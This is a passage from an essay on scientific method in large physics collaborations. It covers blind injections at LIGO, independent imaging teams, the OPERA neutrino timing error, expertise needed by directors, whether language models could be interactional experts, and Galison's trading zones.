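The analysts also had to estimate how often noise could imitate such a signal. They shifted the recording from one detector by more than the time a gravitational wave would need to travel between the sites, so any match had to be accidental. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence* (Abadie, Abbott and colleagues, 2011) reports that 100 shifts showed only that noise would imitate the signal less than once in 23 years. The analysts then applied every possible shift, in steps of five seconds, to four months of data, which gave them the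 equivalent of 200,000 years of noise. It contained five matches at least as strong as the Big Dog, or one every 40,000 years. Because they had searched six categories of event, they multiplied this rate by six and got about one in 7,000 years.

All five accidental matches paired the Big Dog signal at Hanford with noise at Livingston. Excluding the few seconds around the event left no accidental matches. The analysts kept those seconds in, which was cautious because a real signal would then count as noise in the calculation of its own significance.

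An independent committee checked the work, and the members voted unanimously to announce a discovery. On 14 March 2011, Jay Marx opened the envelope in front of 300 people in Arcadia, California, and another 100 on video, and revealed that the signal, known as the Big Dog, was a fake.

The analysts had detected the planted signal, but the envelope described a neutron star merging with a black hole in a different part of the sky, and they had written a paper about two black holes. Within hours they learned that the people who planted the signal had used old software with an outdated model of the waveform and a sign error for one detector. Once the analysts allowed for this, they recovered the right values. Because of the secrecy, hardly anyone could check the injection software, so the planted signal was the only part of the exercise that couldn't go through ordinary review.

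In slides from LIGO (2017), Alan Weinstein describes how not knowing whether a signal was fake gave people dreaming of a Nobel prize a reason for doubt, and gave people who assumed it was fake a reason to stay up. A planted signal can also show whether analysts would throw away a real one. In data from 2005 to 2007, one of two planted signals coincided with an automatic warning about ground vibrations at Livingston, and the search's usual rules would have rejected it. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence in LIGO and Virgo* (2010) says that the analysts would probably have pursued the candidate anyway, but this is hard to judge because they knew by then that it was fake.

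The method takes a lot of work. *Gravitational Waves* (2012), a review of the field, calls the time and effort spent on the Big Dog exercise extreme. The method can also make people doubt real signals. When GW150914, a real signal, arrived, Keith Riles recalls, Weinstein very slowly asked for confirmation that nobody had planted it. Records of planted signals can also go missing. *GW070605* (2026) describes a new search of the old data that found a strong signal, apparently from two merging neutron stars. An investigation showed that it was another fake, which nobody had disclosed.

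### Teams that work apart

In 2017, the Event Horizon Telescope, a network of radio dishes on several continents, observed the black hole at the centre of the galaxy M87. The network had so few dishes that many different images could fit the data, and whoever made the image had to choose among them. Nobody had ever seen a black hole at this scale, and people who expected a ring might choose settings that produced one.

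The collaboration therefore split its imaging experts into four teams and barred them from discussing their images, or even which data looked unreliable, with other teams for seven weeks. *First M87 Event Horizon Telescope Results. IV* (2019) reports that two teams mainly used CLEAN, an established method that builds an image from points of light. The other two used newer methods that search for an image that fits the data and satisfies conditions such as smoothness. All four teams found a ring that was brighter in the south and about 40 microarcseconds across, the size an orange on the Moon would appear from Earth. Their images differed in the ring's thickness and in how its brightness varied around it. One team's ring was more than twice as bright overall as any other team's.

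The agreement is good evidence that no single team's choices created the ring. But all four teams used the same early release of the data, with the same calibration, and knew what theorists expected. To address part of this problem, the collaboration next generated artificial data from four simple shapes, including a disc and a pair of blobs. It tested thousands of settings on this data to find those that reproduced each shape faithfully, which would exclude any that turned a disc into a ring.

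The teams were less isolated when they imaged Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy. There were five teams this time, but everyone already knew about problems in the data from the earlier work. According to *First Sagittarius A* Event Horizon Telescope Results. III* (2023), the teams weren't comfortable submitting a single image, so the organisers let each team submit three. The three images reflected the uncertainty more honestly, but also gave the teams more chances to agree.

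LIGO's separate search programs provide a different kind of check because they look for different things. One compares the data with predicted waveforms from merging stars or black holes, and another looks for a burst of any shape. Slides by Hayama (2011) give the burst search's estimate that noise would produce an event like the Big Dog once every 3.3 years. The threshold for a detection was once every eight years, so the burst search reported none, while the waveform search's estimate was once in 7,000 years. Neither program had malfunctioned, but a search that accepts any shape also accepts more noise, so its failure to detect a signal is only weak evidence that there wasn't one.

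ATLAS and CMS have separate detectors and staff, so they are more independent than any of these teams, but they share many theoretical calculations and both rely on GEANT4.

### When two teams make the same mistake

The value of a second team depends on how likely it is to be wrong when the first team is. Suppose that each team is wrong with probability p, and that ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the teams are always wrong together. Then

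probability that both are wrong = p² + ρp(1 − p)

The p² is what we would get by multiplying the two probabilities, as for two dice. The other term is the covariance, the extra probability that comes from the errors' tendency to occur together. Dividing the whole expression by p gives the chance that the second team is wrong if the first one is. For p = 0.1:

| Correlation ρ | Both teams wrong | Second team wrong, if the first is |
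|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 10% |
| 0.25 | 0.033 | 33% |
| 0.5 | 0.055 | 55% |
| 1 | 0.100 | 100% |

If the teams' errors are unrelated, adding a second team reduces the risk from one in ten to one in a hundred. At a correlation of 0.5, the risk is still more than one in twenty, so shared software or a shared simulation can remove much of the protection. The effect of shared errors may be worse than the table shows, because teams that make unrelated mistakes will usually get different wrong answers and notice the conflict, while teams with the same faulty input will tend to agree.

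Adding more teams doesn't help with a shared fault. If the common data were bad 5% of the time, and each team otherwise had about a 5% chance of making its own mistake, each would be wrong about 10% of the time. Two teams would both be wrong 5.3% of the time, and four teams would all be wrong 5.0% of the time. Nobody can directly measure the correlation between the errors of two real experiments, but physicists can list what the experiments have in common and test those items separately.

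### Neutrinos faster than light

In September 2011, the OPERA collaboration announced that neutrinos had travelled faster than light through 730 km of rock, from CERN to the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy. *Some light on "Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector"* (2011) gives the excess speed as 7.4 km per second. At that speed, the neutrinos would arrive about 60 nanoseconds early on a journey of 2.4 milliseconds.

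The corrected version of *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2011) explains the error. An 8.3 km fibre carried time signals from a satellite receiver on the surface to OPERA's master clock underground. The physicists had measured the delay in 2006 and 2007. When they measured it again in December 2011, it was 73 nanoseconds longer because an optical cable was not connected properly. Less light reached the clock, so its electronics took longer to register each pulse. This made the clock run late and the neutrinos seem to arrive early.

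The clock also ran fast by 0.124 parts per million. Over each 0.6-second cycle, this added up to as much as 74 nanoseconds in the other direction, which offset part of the first error. With both errors corrected, the neutrinos arrived 6.5 nanoseconds early, with a statistical uncertainty of 7.4 nanoseconds and a systematic uncertainty of about 8, which is consistent with travelling at the speed of light.

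Blinding could not have helped, because the cable was loose regardless of what the analysts knew about the answer. Expecting a particular answer helped in this case because it kept people looking for a mistake. If the two faults had cancelled exactly, OPERA's result would have agreed with Einstein's theory, and probably nobody would have checked the cable. A rule that every delay must be measured again before unblinding would have caught the loose cable.

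A second measurement could reveal OPERA's timing error only if it used a different clock. In October and November 2011, CERN sent OPERA very short pulses so that the physicists could match each of 20 neutrinos to the pulse that produced it. This ruled out a mistake in the statistical analysis, but the timing error remained because the cable was still loose. Data from LVD, another detector at Gran Sasso, already contained evidence of the fault. Some cosmic-ray muons pass through both detectors, which are 160 metres apart. The time between the two signals jumped by about 73 nanoseconds in August 2008 and jumped back when somebody fixed the cable. Physicists had been collecting these muons for a different purpose. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector* (Antonello, Aprili and colleagues, 2012) reports a separate measurement of neutrinos from the same beam, which agrees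 with OPERA's corrected result.

### The particle at 750 GeV

In December 2015, ATLAS and CMS both reported a small excess of photon pairs at around 750 GeV, six times the mass of the Higgs boson. No established theory had predicted a particle at that mass.

*Search for resonances in diphoton events at √s = 13 TeV* (ATLAS Collaboration, 2016) puts the excess at up to 3.9 sigma for that mass, or about one chance in 20,000. Correcting for the look-elsewhere effect lowered this to 2.1 sigma, or about one in 56. CMS had 2.8 to 2.9 sigma at 760 GeV and less than 1 sigma overall, according to *LHC 750 GeV Diphoton excess in a radiative seesaw model* (2015). Adding earlier CMS data raised these figures to 3.4 and 1.6 sigma.

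Neither collaboration claimed a discovery, but theorists wrote hundreds of papers. *First interpretation of the 750 GeV di-photon resonance at the LHC* (2015) combined the two excesses, estimated an overall significance of more than 3 sigma, and called this strong evidence for new physics. The argument was reasonable in that two separate detectors had found something in nearly the same place, but the collaborations carry out many searches, and in a hundred of them we should expect about two flukes of 2.1 sigma. *Physics at the LHC Run-2 and Beyond* (2016) considers the correction for all these searches hard or impossible to calculate properly.

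The bump's significance also depended on the curve that ATLAS used for the background. In *The Significance of the 750 GeV Fluctuation in the ATLAS Run 2* (2016), Davis, Fairbairn and colleagues argued that the far more numerous low-mass events had almost entirely determined the curve, so it fitted badly near 750 GeV. With a more flexible curve, they got a significance of 2 sigma, compared with ATLAS's 3.9.

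By the summer of 2016 both collaborations had more data, and the bump was gone. The philosopher Sophie Ritson, who interviewed members of both teams, says in The HPS Podcast's *Sophie Ritson on 'Collaboration in Science'* that it was a statistical fluctuation and that nobody had made a mistake in interpreting it. Blinding can stop analysts from enlarging a fluke but can't prevent one. Independent teams can also both see a fluke, because p² is greater than zero even when the correlation is zero. In this case two unrelated flukes near the same mass looked like confirmation, and only data from new collisions could show whether the bump was real.

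### The mass of the W boson

The W boson carries the weak force, which is responsible for some kinds of radioactivity. In 2022 the CDF collaboration, which had run a detector at Fermilab's Tevatron collider, announced a W mass of 80,433.5 ± 9.4 MeV (1 MeV is a thousandth of a GeV). This was about 7 sigma above the theoretical prediction and higher than most earlier measurements. ATLAS later obtained 80,366.5 ± 15.9 MeV, and CMS obtained 80,360.2 ± 9.9 MeV in *High-precision measurement of the W boson mass with the CMS experiment* (2024). The ATLAS and CMS values both agree with the theory.

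The CDF and CMS measurements of the W boson's mass differ by 73 MeV. Their combined uncertainty is √(9.4² + 9.9²), or about 14 MeV, so the gap is more than 5 sigma and is very unlikely to be due to chance. At least one of the teams has probably missed or underestimated a systematic error. A mistake of only 0.09% in the muon momentum scale would account for the whole difference. When a W boson decays to a muon and a neutrino, the neutrino escapes, so physicists infer the mass mainly from the muon's momentum.

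Blinding helps keep analysts from drifting towards the answer they expect. CDF's result was far from the expected one, so this bias is unlikely to explain it. The bias is more of a concern for ATLAS and CMS, whose physicists knew both the prediction and CDF's value, and a secret offset is the right protection for them.

Independence has been more useful here, because the conflict came to light only when other collaborations measured the same mass with other detectors. A second team working on CDF's data could have found a bug in the analysis, but its result would still have depended on the same detector. ATLAS and CMS are not fully independent of each other, because both use proton-proton collisions and similar models of what is inside a proton, whereas the Tevatron collided protons with antiprotons. An error in those models could shift the ATLAS and CMS results in the same direction. CDF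 can't take new data to test its own value, because the Tevatron shut down in 2011.

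## How can someone direct specialists they could not replace?

When two groups in a collaboration give different answers, somebody has to decide whether to ask for another test and which group to believe. That person can rarely do either group's job. Barry Barish, a particle physicist, led the design of an experiment for the Superconducting Super Collider until the US Congress cancelled the collider in 1993, according to URA's *Board of Trustees*. In February 1994 he took over LIGO, which had recently received disastrous reviews, according to Caltech Archives' *Barry C. Barish Oral History Interview*.

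Directors like Barish make technical decisions about fields in which they have never done research, and the specialists in those fields have to respect those decisions. Collins and Sanders (2007), in *They give you the keys and say 'drive it!'*, argue that directors rely on two kinds of expertise that don't require them to do the specialists' work. Harry Collins is a sociologist who has studied gravitational-wave physicists since 1972, and Gary Sanders was LIGO's project manager.

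### Learning to talk physics

Contributory expertise is the ability to do the work of a specialty. According to a review in American Scientist (2008), the standard example is the ability to perform experiments in a specialised science. Interactional expertise is fluency in the language of a specialty without the ability to do its work.

In *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics*, Collins (2016) describes how he became fluent. He interviewed 22 scientists in the 1970s, but his closest contact with the field began in the mid-1990s. For about ten years he went to nearly every conference and workshop the physicists held, and talked physics with them over coffee and meals. He still couldn't do a calculation, contribute to a paper or help build the apparatus.

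Collins thinks this is possible because a community and an individual learn differently. There would be no language of tennis if nobody played, but one person can come to understand the game just by talking to players, though she won't learn to play it that way. In *Expertise Revisited I* (2015), Collins and Robert Evans, his colleague at Cardiff University, add a bolder claim, the strong interactional hypothesis, that someone who has only talked with specialists could, in principle, become indistinguishable from them in any test that uses language alone. They admit that they did not really believe this when they began testing it on blind people in 2007.

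An argument between Collins and Barish in 2000 gives an idea of the fluency required. Collins, repeating a disaffected LIGO scientist's criticism, claimed that Barish didn't know enough about noise to build the four-kilometre detectors with confidence. Barish replied that a 40-metre prototype had already reduced the noise to about the level LIGO needed. A gravitational wave stretches a detector in proportion to its length, so the same noise would matter a hundred times less in arms a hundred times longer.

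But Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, a way of getting more light into the arms. It had not, and the big detectors would need it. Barish agreed that adding it could bring new noise, but he expected hard work and no fundamental obstacle.

Most people can follow this exchange once someone has explained it, but few could have thought of Collins's question. Collins and Evans warn that a clear explanation can make readers feel they understand a science when they don't. A director who has just heard a good presentation runs the same risk.

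### Seven questions and nine judges

Collins tested his fluency with an imitation game, in which a person pretends to belong to a group and members of the group try to catch them out. A gravitational-wave physicist emailed seven technical questions to Collins and to another physicist in the field. Nine other gravitational-wave physicists then read both sets of answers, knowing that one set came from Collins. Seven could not tell which was his, and the other two thought Collins was the physicist.

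The rules helped Collins. The organisers banned mathematical questions and edited out clues from writing style, and nobody asked personal questions, such as who had supervised his doctorate. The two votes for him also mean little, because two people guessing at random would both be wrong a quarter of the time. Even nine failures leave considerable doubt, because if 28% of all such physicists could have identified him, nine picked at random would still all fail about 5% of the time (0.72⁹). All the judges also read the same answers from the same two people, so the test can't show how often other outsiders would pass.

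Experiments with blind people give better evidence that the fluency comes from conversation. Blind people pretending to be sighted do much better than sighted people pretending to be blind. Collins attributes this to blind people spending their lives talking with sighted people, while few sighted people spend much time talking with blind people.

In 2015, after several years of less contact with the field, Collins took a longer test. Bangalore Sathyaprakash, a physicist at Cardiff, set eight questions, such as how ten times more laser power would affect a detector's sensitivity. This time Collins also collected answers from other kinds of people. Markers gave each answer one to four points without knowing who had written it, for a maximum of 32.

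| Who answered | Marks from four gravitational-wave physicists | Marks from two social scientists who knew Collins's work | Marks from two other social scientists | Marks from Collins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 | 23 |
| Three astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| Two social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 20 | 19 | 11 |
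| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 | 28 |

The specialists marked Collins close to their own colleagues and well above the astronomers, who worked in the same department as the gravitational-wave physicists. So the questions could separate people who knew the field from those who didn't, which the earlier test could not show. The social scientists with no connection to the subject gave everyone similar marks. A director with no fluency at all would presumably be just as unable to tell who knew the field.

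When Collins marked the answers himself, he thought the physicists were wrong about why someone might build a detector underground. As he remembered it, the main reason was to escape small changes in gravity as the wind moved the air above, which had been the accepted view ten years earlier. Physicists had since found that tiny ripples in the ground mattered more. Collins had missed the change because he no longer went to most of the meetings, and he concluded that interactional expertise fades without constant contact.

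Collins could catch up on technical points like this one with a short conversation, but keeping up with the people was much harder. In the first two days after GW150914 arrived, he saved 104 emails from 45 members of the collaboration, and he knew only about 20 of those members even slightly. A few years earlier he might have known 40. When he told one scientist that an argument seemed weird, the scientist agreed, but added that it was perhaps less weird considering who had made it. Collins didn't know the person who had made the argument well enough to understand the remark.

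### What a director has to judge

A spokesperson who settles a dispute between a paper's authors and its reviewers must judge whether the reviewers have found a real weakness or are asking for one more test out of habit. A physics convener has to decide when an analysis is ready for review, though she may know some of her working group's methods first-hand and others only from discussion. A project manager choosing between technologies that don't yet work has to estimate which team is being too optimistic.

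In all these cases the director can ask a question like the one Collins asked about power recycling, and see whether the specialist has an answer. She can also consider who is speaking. Scientists who champion a method often insist that rival methods will fail and that their own is simple and ready. Collins, Evans and Weinel (2016), in *Expertise revisited II*, note that skilled managers know when to discount such claims. Gravitational-wave physicists told Collins that they judged each other's experiments partly by the experimenter's past failures and by whether they had worked together. They also mentioned nationality and the university's prestige, which are much worse guides. A director could pick up these prejudices along with the language.

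Collins and Sanders use the term "referred expertise" for experience in one specialty that helps someone judge another. Sanders himself had such experience. He earned a doctorate in high-energy physics in 1971, managed LIGO in the 1990s and later managed the Thirty Meter Telescope, according to Caltech Archives' *Gary H. Sanders Oral History Interview*. For example, someone who built a detector and saw a component pass every bench test but fail in the tunnel will know to ask a laser specialist how long a prototype has run without a fault.

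Collins, Evans and Weinel later divided this idea in two. What a manager has learned about scientists, such as how they exaggerate, carries over directly to a new field. Technical knowledge carries over only if the manager is fluent in the new field. A particle physicist may know a lot about reducing electrical noise, but she can't apply that knowledge to LIGO until she understands what disturbs the mirrors.

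The evidence that referred expertise leads to good decisions is thin. Collins and Sanders base their account on interviews with two directors, and successful managers may not know why their decisions worked. LIGO's success is compatible with the theory, but it had other advantages. According to an account in CERN Courier, LIGO already had plenty of people who understood the physics and the interferometers, and its main challenge was finding experts to develop difficult new technologies. It recruited very good people to strengthen its engineering and project management.

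A director doesn't need to be fluent in every specialty. Collins and colleagues point out that some specialists can work to a specification, such as solving equations, while the people who asked for the work take responsibility for fitting it in. CMS's photon calibrators did something similar with the muon group's numbers. Fluency matters more where one group's decisions affect another's. *Talk to Me* (2018), a case study of large scientific software projects, reports that the most useful expertise lay between areas, such as between developers and the users of their code. Frequent face-to-face conversation was important for finding and using other people's expertise.

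Fluency doesn't give a person the right to decide, either. Collins thought he had argued quite well against Barish, but nothing depended on his opinion, and he accepted that the decision belonged to Barish, who would have to take responsibility for it.

### Can conversation replace practice?

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that computers would never be intelligent the way humans are without bodies to move around in the world. Doug Lenat, an AI researcher, answered with the case of Madeleine, a woman described by the neurologist Oliver Sacks. She had been almost totally disabled from birth but spoke fluently. Collins took her as evidence that people can learn about practical life through conversation.

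Dreyfus and another philosopher, Evan Selinger, objected that Madeleine still had a body with a front and a back, so language was not her only source of understanding. Collins replied that if such a minimal body is enough, people don't need much of a body to learn everything practical. That is fair, but her case is weak evidence, because Collins and Evans concede that Sacks was writing for a different purpose and is not a reliable source here. Directors have usually had years of practice in some other science anyway.

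A milder objection is that people understand a specialty better if they practise it as well as talk about it. Collins and Evans accept that Ribeiro's research seems to show this, but they answer that people who spend more time in the workshop also hear more of the talk there, so the conversation might explain the difference. Testing this would require comparing people who had heard the same amount of talk but done different amounts of practical work. Even if conversation is enough for understanding, it doesn't teach the hands-on skill that experimenters find hard to put into words.

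Critics have also attacked the definitions. Goddiksen disputed the concept in 2014, and Collins and colleagues attribute part of that criticism to the unclear boundary between interactional and contributory expertise. A peer reviewer who has never worked in a specialty seems to have only the interactional kind, yet a good review contributes to the science. Collins and colleagues admit that they haven't solved this problem, but reply that the distinction is useful in clear cases and that the unclear ones cause no serious practical trouble.

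This seems mostly right for directors. It makes little difference whether we call Barish an interactional expert in gravitational waves or a contributory expert from another field. But it would matter if a collaboration assumed that someone who could discuss a specialist's work fluently could also take it over. If the imagined CMS calibrator died, her manager might explain very well what the radiation-damage calculation was for and still be unable to repair it.

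Collins and Evans also accuse Goddiksen of counting classroom teaching as a source of interactional expertise. They argue that classes teach settled science, whereas people at the frontier have to know which papers their colleagues take seriously. The 2015 test offers some support for this. The astronomers as a group scored only two marks more than the social scientists who knew Collins's work. The astronomer who did best had attended seminars on gravitational waves, served on review committees and read popular articles.

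### Expertise that belongs to a team

If no individual has all the expertise needed, perhaps the team does. In *We Should Redefine Scientific Expertise*, Uygun Tunç defines an expert as a reliable informant, someone who answers questions competently, honestly and completely. She proposes asking first what competence a question requires, and then who has it. The expert may be one scientist, a scientist with a computer, or a whole collaboration.

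She includes honesty mainly because of the case of Diederik Stapel, a social psychologist who designed elaborate experiments and then invented the data. Journals retracted 59 of his papers. He had the knowledge and skill that most definitions of an expert require, and he used them to make his fraud harder to detect.

The proposal explains well how an outsider can ask ATLAS for the mass of the Higgs boson and get a reliable answer from the spokesperson that no member could have worked out alone. Uygun Tunç is more willing here to treat a collaboration as an agent than in her work on who knows a result, where she argued that individuals possess the knowledge. But her proposal is less useful inside the collaboration. If the calibrators and the analysts disagree, a director can't consult the team's expertise as a whole and has to judge between people.

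### Could a language model be an interactional expert?

Collins's reply to Dreyfus seems to imply that language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could understand a specialty without having a body. If a person can understand a specialty through its language alone, a program trained on an enormous amount of text might do so too.

Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, accepts that his approach is in one way friendly to language models, but argues that training on the internet is very different from growing up in a society. A child learns in her family to speak and to tell truth from lies, long before she enters a profession. A language model has no such stage, and people try to correct its behaviour after training. When Collins asked ChatGPT who he was, it listed six of his books. One had the wrong title and date, one apparently didn't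 exist, and two had altered titles of other people's books. This anecdote is old by the field's standards and is weak evidence about current models.

Collins and Thorne (2026) argue in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* that scientists learn to recognise fringe science mainly by talking in small closed groups, which language models can't join. They cite an earlier survey in which Collins sent gravitational-wave physicists a professional-looking paper by a physics professor, which argued that detectors like LIGO could not work. The physicists recognised it as fringe science and ignored it. Their reasons included that they had never heard of the author or the journal and that they thought attacks on relativity were out of date.

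Several of the physicists' reasons concern the written record, though, and a program could check whether an author had published much or whether a journal mostly cited itself. Collins and Thorne concede that a model might reach similar verdicts from text, but they worry that it would do so by measuring how common an idea is, and would therefore reject every radical new one. Physicists can reject good new ideas too, and one physicist surveyed mentioned the risk of missing an unknown Einstein. Someone could test who makes this mistake more often by giving the physicists and a model old papers whose fate is known, provided the model had not been trained on what happened next.

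Collins and Thorne also imagine placing a model among gravitational-wave physicists to learn from their conversation, as Collins did. They think it would still lack a general apprenticeship in physics, but Collins lacks one too and counts as an interactional expert, so that lack can't be enough to disqualify a model. A collaboration could also give a model its emails, which Collins and Thorne treat as a continuation of conversation between people who know each other. Collins's difficulty with the emails of 2015 suggests that they would be hard to interpret without knowing the writers, but a model with twenty years of emails might learn a good deal about whose arguments tend to hold up.

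Collins and Thorne's broadest claim is that models appear to get cleverer because people write more for them to learn from or correct them by hand, not because the models reason better. In 2023 ChatGPT failed an altered version of the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle about choosing doors in a game show, and a year or so later models were solving it. Collins and Thorne attribute the change to human writing about the puzzle. They then invented another version, which models answered very differently from people, and predicted that the models would soon catch up. But models would also catch up if they reasoned better. A fairer test would use puzzles that nobody had published or discussed anywhere a model could learn from.

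*More problems of large language models* (2026) classifies 13 kinds of failure and illustrates each with an example. Some are failures of reflexivity, the habit of examining one's own thinking. Collins and Thorne say that people assess their own expertise before making a claim and that language models do not. A director needs this ability to notice when a discussion has gone beyond what she understands. One example of each failure shows that it can happen, but not whether it happens more often with language models than with people.

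A model could take Collins's original test, and the rules would suit it because they excluded personal questions and stylistic clues. Passing would be evidence that the model was fluent in the technical substance of the field, but would not show whether it could tell which colleague to believe, the skill Collins found hardest to keep.

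## How do specialists with different vocabularies work together?

Collins spent about ten years at conferences becoming fluent in one branch of physics. Most members of a collaboration never learn a second specialty that well, yet they regularly exchange results with people who use different words or use the same words for different things. Peter Galison, a historian of physics, tried to explain how they do this in his book *Image and Logic* (1997) and his essay *Trading Zone*.

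Galison divides physicists into theorists, experimenters and instrument makers, each group with its own journals, conferences and standards of proof. A revolution in one group does not necessarily disrupt the others. When quantum mechanics overturned theory in 1926 and 1927, experimenters went on measuring spectra and specific heats much as before. Galison uses the term "trading zone" for a setting where such groups meet and coordinate their work through a limited shared language. They can agree on how to make an exchange even when they disagree about what they are exchanging.

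He borrowed the idea from anthropologists. In one Colombian valley, some peasants hide a banknote in their hand while a priest baptises a child. They believe the note receives the baptism, and that after they spend it, it will come back to them with other notes. A landowner who takes the note in his shop doesn't believe this, but he and the peasant can still agree on the price of eggs.

### Four theories of one electron

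In the early 1900s, physicists disagreed about the nature of the electron's mass. Max Abraham thought the electron was a rigid charged sphere whose mass came entirely from its own electromagnetic field. Hendrik Lorentz agreed about the field but thought the sphere flattened as it moved. Henri Poincaré added a force to stop the flattened electron from blowing apart. Albert Einstein began with how clocks and rulers measure time and space, and didn't try to explain mass by electromagnetism.

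The philosopher Thomas Kuhn argued that mass in Einstein's physics and mass in Newton's are different concepts, and that people can measure them in the same way only at low speeds. But when the experimenters Kaufmann and Bucherer measured the mass of very fast electrons by bending their paths with electric and magnetic fields, four theorists with competing theories all accepted that the measurements could help decide between them. When Kaufmann's results went against Lorentz's hypothesis, Lorentz said he would have to abandon it. Einstein doubted that Kaufmann had done the experiment well, but he still calculated what his own theory predicted for it.

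To test each other's theories of the electron, the physicists only had to agree about electric fields, photographic plates and how far each theory predicted the electrons' paths would bend. This is good evidence that people with different concepts can test each other's claims.

### Pidgins and creoles

A pidgin is a language that people build from parts of two or more languages to trade or work together. It has a small vocabulary and simple grammar, and nobody grows up speaking it. If it expands until children can learn it as their first language, linguists call it a creole.

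Galison's example is Police Motu, from what is now Papua New Guinea. The Motu people used a simplified version of their language to trade pots and sea products for game. Under British rule, the police, many of whom were not Motu, adopted it and extended it to cover their work. They often arrested men of high standing, who took the language home to their villages after their release.

The British imposed their rule by force, so this exchange was hardly voluntary. Harry Collins, Robert Evans and Michael Gorman classify trading zones by whether the groups cooperate or one coerces the other, and whether their cultures merge or stay separate. The physicists who studied the electron cooperated and kept their cultures separate. Coercion matters because a group that adopts another's terms under pressure may still doubt them in private, and an observer could mistake its compliance for agreement.

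Some exchanges need only a jargon, which is more limited than a pidgin. During the Second World War, the theorist Julian Schwinger worked on radar at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Engineers couldn't use their usual circuit calculations for microwaves because the waves were about as long as the components and leaked out of them. Schwinger solved the equations for the electromagnetic field inside hollow pipes, then replaced each awkward section of pipe with imaginary circuit components that had the same effect from a distance. The engineers could then use familiar algebra without learning his field theory.

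After the war, Schwinger used the same strategy in the quantum theory of electrons, putting the details he couldn't calculate into a few measurable quantities. He credited his radar work with leading him to this approach.

### Simulating a bomb with random numbers

Galison's *Computer Simulations and the Trading Zone* applies the language comparison to the Monte Carlo method, which uses random numbers to simulate processes too complicated to calculate directly. ATLAS and CMS simulate their collisions this way.

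The method came from Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, where physicists needed to know how neutrons spread through the core of a bomb. They couldn't measure this closely enough or solve the equations. The hydrogen bomb was even harder to study, because it would work at around a hundred million degrees and no laboratory could produce a controlled version.

Stanislaw Ulam and Nicholas Metropolis explained the solution in 1949 using the card game solitaire. Nobody can calculate the probability of winning, but anyone can play many games and count the wins. To do the same for neutrons, John von Neumann began with the probability λ that a neutron travels a distance d without hitting anything:

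λ = 10^(−f × d)

where f depends on the material. The computer picks a random number between 0 and 1, uses it as λ and solves for d. If f is 0.1 per centimetre, then λ = 0.5 gives a distance of 3 cm and λ = 0.01 gives 20 cm. It also has to choose, with the right probabilities, whether the neutron bounces off a nucleus, is absorbed, or splits the nucleus and releases more neutrons. After following enough neutrons, the physicists can count what happened to them.

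The computer also had to produce the random numbers. Von Neumann's recipe was to square a number, take the middle digits and repeat. For example, 1234 squared is 01522756, which gives 5227, and 5227 squared is 27321529, which gives 3215. These numbers aren't truly random, since anyone who knows the rule can predict them, and von Neumann joked that people who made random digits by arithmetic were "in a state of sin". The recipe so puzzled a physicist at the Oak Ridge laboratory that work on the method stopped there until von Neumann explained it. He admitted that the sequence would eventually repeat, but he needed only a few thousand numbers that passed some simple tests, such as containing each digit about equally often.

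In 1949 von Neumann estimated that one person would need 211 years to simulate a hydrogen bomb by hand. Most of the people who did such calculations were women, and several women, including Klara von Neumann and Adele Goldstine, programmed the machines that replaced hand calculation.

### What nobody had to agree on

Specialists from many fields adopted the Monte Carlo method but disagreed about what it was. Statisticians saw a familiar sampling technique and didn't understand the excitement about it. A programmer at Harwell, the British atomic research centre, considered it one numerical tool among many. Gilbert King, an industrial chemist, thought it was closer to nature than any equation, because molecules move at random and the equation for their spread is only an approximation. Two applied mathematicians, John Hammersley and Keith Morton, called the randomness "a nuisance and a necessary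 evil" and wanted to remove as much of it as possible.

The specialists could work together because each group needed only part of what the others knew. Physicists supplied the problems and the probability of each kind of collision. They had to make and test random-looking numbers, but they didn't need a theory of what randomness is. Mathematicians supplied Courant's criterion, a test of whether a step-by-step calculation will stay stable, which others could apply without being able to prove it. A programmer could presumably use a table of collision probabilities without knowing the nuclear physics behind it. Robert Richtmyer, who led the theory division at Los Alamos, turned von Neumann's reactor calculation into a bomb calculation by leaving out one material, letting another undergo fission, and keeping the rest of the procedure the same.

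Everyone also learned tricks for getting more precise answers. Suppose a computer simulates 1,000 neutrons hitting a concrete shield and 10 get through. The random scatter is about √10, or roughly 30% of the result. If the programmer makes neutrons ten times more likely to get through and counts each one that does as a tenth of a neutron, about 100 will get through and the scatter falls to roughly 10%. Chemists simulating molecules could use this trick as easily as physicists simulating neutrons.

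Galison calls this shared set of procedures a pidgin. By the 1960s simulation had its own journals, theorems and experts, and people could spend their whole careers on it, so he says the pidgin had become a creole. In Collins, Evans and Gorman's terms, the groups had cooperated and produced a merged culture, but only among the simulators, while the nuclear physicists and chemists were drifting further apart. The simulators also had trouble winning respect, and physicists argued for decades over whether a student who had "only" simulated something deserved a doctorate.

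### Does the comparison with language explain much?

The Monte Carlo story can be explained without linguistics. People from several fields learned the same techniques, found them useful and eventually formed a new field. The comparison with languages would add something if it helped predict which exchanges will grow into specialties and which will remain a few borrowed words. It suggests that exchanges grow when people use them for more purposes, as happened with both Police Motu and the Monte Carlo method. But a single case that the historian chose because it fits is a poor test.

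The comparison to pidgins also gives too little credit to people who know several fields well. Pidgins are most useful to people who can't speak each other's languages. Von Neumann moved easily between bombs, weather forecasting and fluid flow, which makes him more like a native speaker of several languages. If a few people like him did most of the early work, the shared procedures may have mattered less than having someone who understood both sides. People with what Collins calls interactional expertise can partly fill that role.

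Galison says that shared bits of apparatus and fragments of theory matter too, along with the trading languages. Including them makes his account more realistic, but it also means that almost anything two groups share can count as part of the language.

### Things that several groups use

Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer proposed a different explanation, that groups can cooperate without agreeing by sharing "boundary objects", which each group uses for its own purposes. *Justification and Interlaced Knowledge at ATLAS, CERN* (Tuertscher, Garud and Kumaraswamy, 2014) gives examples such as standard ways of plotting results, progress charts, and simulation output. An engineer might use a progress chart to find out when a part will arrive, and a manager might use the same chart to see who is late, without either having to learn the other's job.

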